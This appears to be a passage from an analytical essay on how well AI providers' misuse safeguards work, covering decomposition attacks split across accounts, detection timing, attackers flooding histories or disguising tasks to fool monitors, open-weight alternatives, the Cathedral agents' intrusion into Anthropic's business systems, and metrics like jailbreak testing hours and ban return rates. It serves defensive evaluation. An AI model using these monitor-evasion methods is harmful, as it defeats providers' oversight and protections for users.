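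Magnet is also limited to attacks whose components experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker keeps one account and doesn't adapt. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor relying on requests alone can reliably stop work divided among accounts while rarely blocking honest users, if attackers can retry and the provider can't link their accounts. Providers then need something more, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account. This is the closest result to a proof that a guarantee is impossible. But it applies only when the provider can't link the accounts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have linked thousands through payments, timing and similar prompts.

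A detector also has to flag an attack in time to stop it. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late to prevent the theft, while a flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who hasn't yet done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues therefore counted a detection only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. On divided tasks, all the monitors did poorly by this measure, including those that were good at identifying whether a transcript was harmful.

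### Use that a provider can't see

A provider can analyse only the requests it receives. Isak and Dressman didn't test attackers who send each part of a project to whichever model is least likely to recognise the harm, but they expect this to work better than using one model. Information shared between companies would help, but only if it arrived before the attacker finished. The criminals who stole keys for several providers at once show that misuse across providers is a real risk.

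Providers also agree not to fully monitor some use. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap with automated checks for customers with zero data retention. Providers can also fail to monitor their own use, as OpenAI did when it ran ExploitGym without its reasoning monitors.

No provider controls who uses open-weight models, which can reduce the benefit of securing a company's own service. They don't affect whether the company can secure it. OpenAI, for example, could in principle stop all misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra while criminals used a downloaded Chinese model.

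In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) concludes that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective" and that sophisticated users can turn to open models instead. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, usually lag the leading models by about six months to a year, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. Safeguards on a leading hosted model therefore mainly limit misuse of abilities that open models don't have yet.

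An attacker may be able to make up some of the difference by spending more on computing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small open model that, given more computing power for each answer, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They warn that attackers could do this instead of trying to jailbreak a better-protected model. The extra computing costs money, however, and may not help with a task that the open model can't do at all.

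### Attackers adapt, and so do providers

Attackers can also study a safeguard and change their methods. Isak and Dressman flooded a user's history with repeated suspicious messages to see whether detectors would miss the rest. Their compression detector caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, and Magnet caught 66%, down from 73%. Pramod and colleagues expect results on any fixed test to overestimate real safety, because real attackers can invent attacks the test doesn't contain. The same caution applies to the 93.1% that Alfano and colleagues reported for their cyber probe, which was trained on attacks from automated testers and outside vendors.

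Brown and colleagues let six testers attack their monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. The testers made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that they could disguise related tasks so that the system put the tasks in different groups, and the researchers changed the grouping to make this harder. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead it with false evidence, such as invented approvals.

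The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do. Testers who were refining a jailbreak tried many versions of it from different accounts, and the monitor could detect the similarity. An attacker who can practice on a private copy of a similar model will leave fewer such signs for the provider to detect, which is one way open-weight models weaken hosted safeguards.

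### The Cathedral intrusion

Providers also depend on software they didn't write. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. None of the accounts includes the software's name.

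Cathedral said its agents broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's coverage, adds that those systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

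Cathedral and Anthropic agree on much of this but draw different conclusions. Cathedral argued that ordinary business software could undermine even the most advanced organizations, and that the defenses protecting America's most sensitive technology hadn't kept up with attackers. Anthropic answered that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts could be true, since the 12 hours may not include the failed attempts.

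Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and informed federal officials. But "some of the activity" implies that its monitoring missed the rest, or at least hadn't flagged it yet.

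The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some terms of the bug-bounty programme (which pays outsiders who find and report flaws) and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic's published rules explain part of the dispute but don't resolve it. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies own or run, including those of its service providers, so the policy didn't cover the test if a supplier ran the software. Anthropic also asks bug-bounty researchers to get its written confirmation before revealing a flaw to anyone else. It isn't clear whether Cathedral had that confirmation when The Washington Post reviewed a draft of its report.

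Anthropic can't give outsiders permission to attack another company's systems, so the exclusion makes sense. But criminals don't respect it, and it leaves software suppliers less thoroughly tested than Anthropic's own code. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

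A provider can secure its own code and still be exposed through a supplier or, as with Mythos Preview, a contractor. Other companies also depend on technology that providers introduce. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many still lacked fixes in late November. The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, but a company that connects Claude to its files through flawed software could still lose data.

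### What an imperfect safeguard can achieve

Together, these premises make a strong case against a guarantee, but they have little bearing on whether a particular safeguard is worth having. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business software, but by Anthropic's account they never reached the model weights, so the company apparently protected the asset an intelligence service would most want.

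A safeguard can also be useful if it makes misuse harder or delays it. If a jailbreak takes a skilled person three months to find, most scammers will choose an easier method. Even a determined attacker has to wait, and defenders can use that time to repair software. Rescorla argues that society should concentrate on limiting the harm that follows misuse, because it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. That is sensible advice about open models, but a hosted provider can work on preventing misuse as well as limiting its harm.

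To judge how much a safeguard achieves, outsiders need measurements. Providers often publish the number of hours that experts spent trying to break it. Anthropic's outside testers, for example, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. If successes come at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000r)

The chance that the testers would find no jailbreak is 5% if r is about 0.003, or one success in roughly 330 hours. The test is good evidence against a jailbreak that is much easier to find than that, but it can't exclude one that takes a few hundred hours. A forum with 100 members of similar skill could spend 400 hours searching over a weekend. Most hobbyists are less skilled than the testers, which helps the provider, but some intelligence services may be better.

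If a company offers a large bug bounty for a working jailbreak and nobody claims it, such a jailbreak is probably hard to find. This is weak evidence if few people tried, or if a criminal buyer would pay more. Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, reports that OpenAI was raising its bounties in November. Higher bounties should attract more testers, but outsiders can't use them to judge how hard an attack is unless OpenAI also publishes how many people tried and what they found.

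Brown and colleagues also measured detection delay in steps. At a setting that caught 85% of attacks, 99% of the attacks had ended or triggered a flag within about 25 harmful steps. For an ordinary monitor that caught 68%, the comparable figure was 37 steps. A provider could publish a similar figure for its real cases, in days or requests.

The delay should be read together with the rate at which banned users return. Suppose each account lasts d days before the provider bans it, and a fraction r of banned users come back each time. The average abuser then has access for

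D = d / (1 − r)

If accounts last 10 days and 90% of users return, D is 100 days. Halving the detection time to 5 days reduces D to 50, as does reducing the return rate to 80%, perhaps through stricter identity checks. A provider that knows both numbers can work out which improvement would be cheaper, but a count of bans alone isn't enough.

| Measure | What providers have published | What is still missing |
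|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak | Results broken down by the testers' skill and access |
| Bug bounties | Rewards and rules | How many people tried and failed |
| Detection delay | Two weeks from the first confirmed attack for GTG-1002 | Dates for most other cases |
| Return after bans | Examples of networks replacing their accounts | The share of banned users who return |
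| Mistaken bans | 42,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans reversed on appeal | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

The return rate is the hardest of these to measure. A provider can count only the returning users it recognises, so one with weak detection would report a misleadingly low rate. Before OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, it would have counted the attacker as a banned user who hadn't come back.
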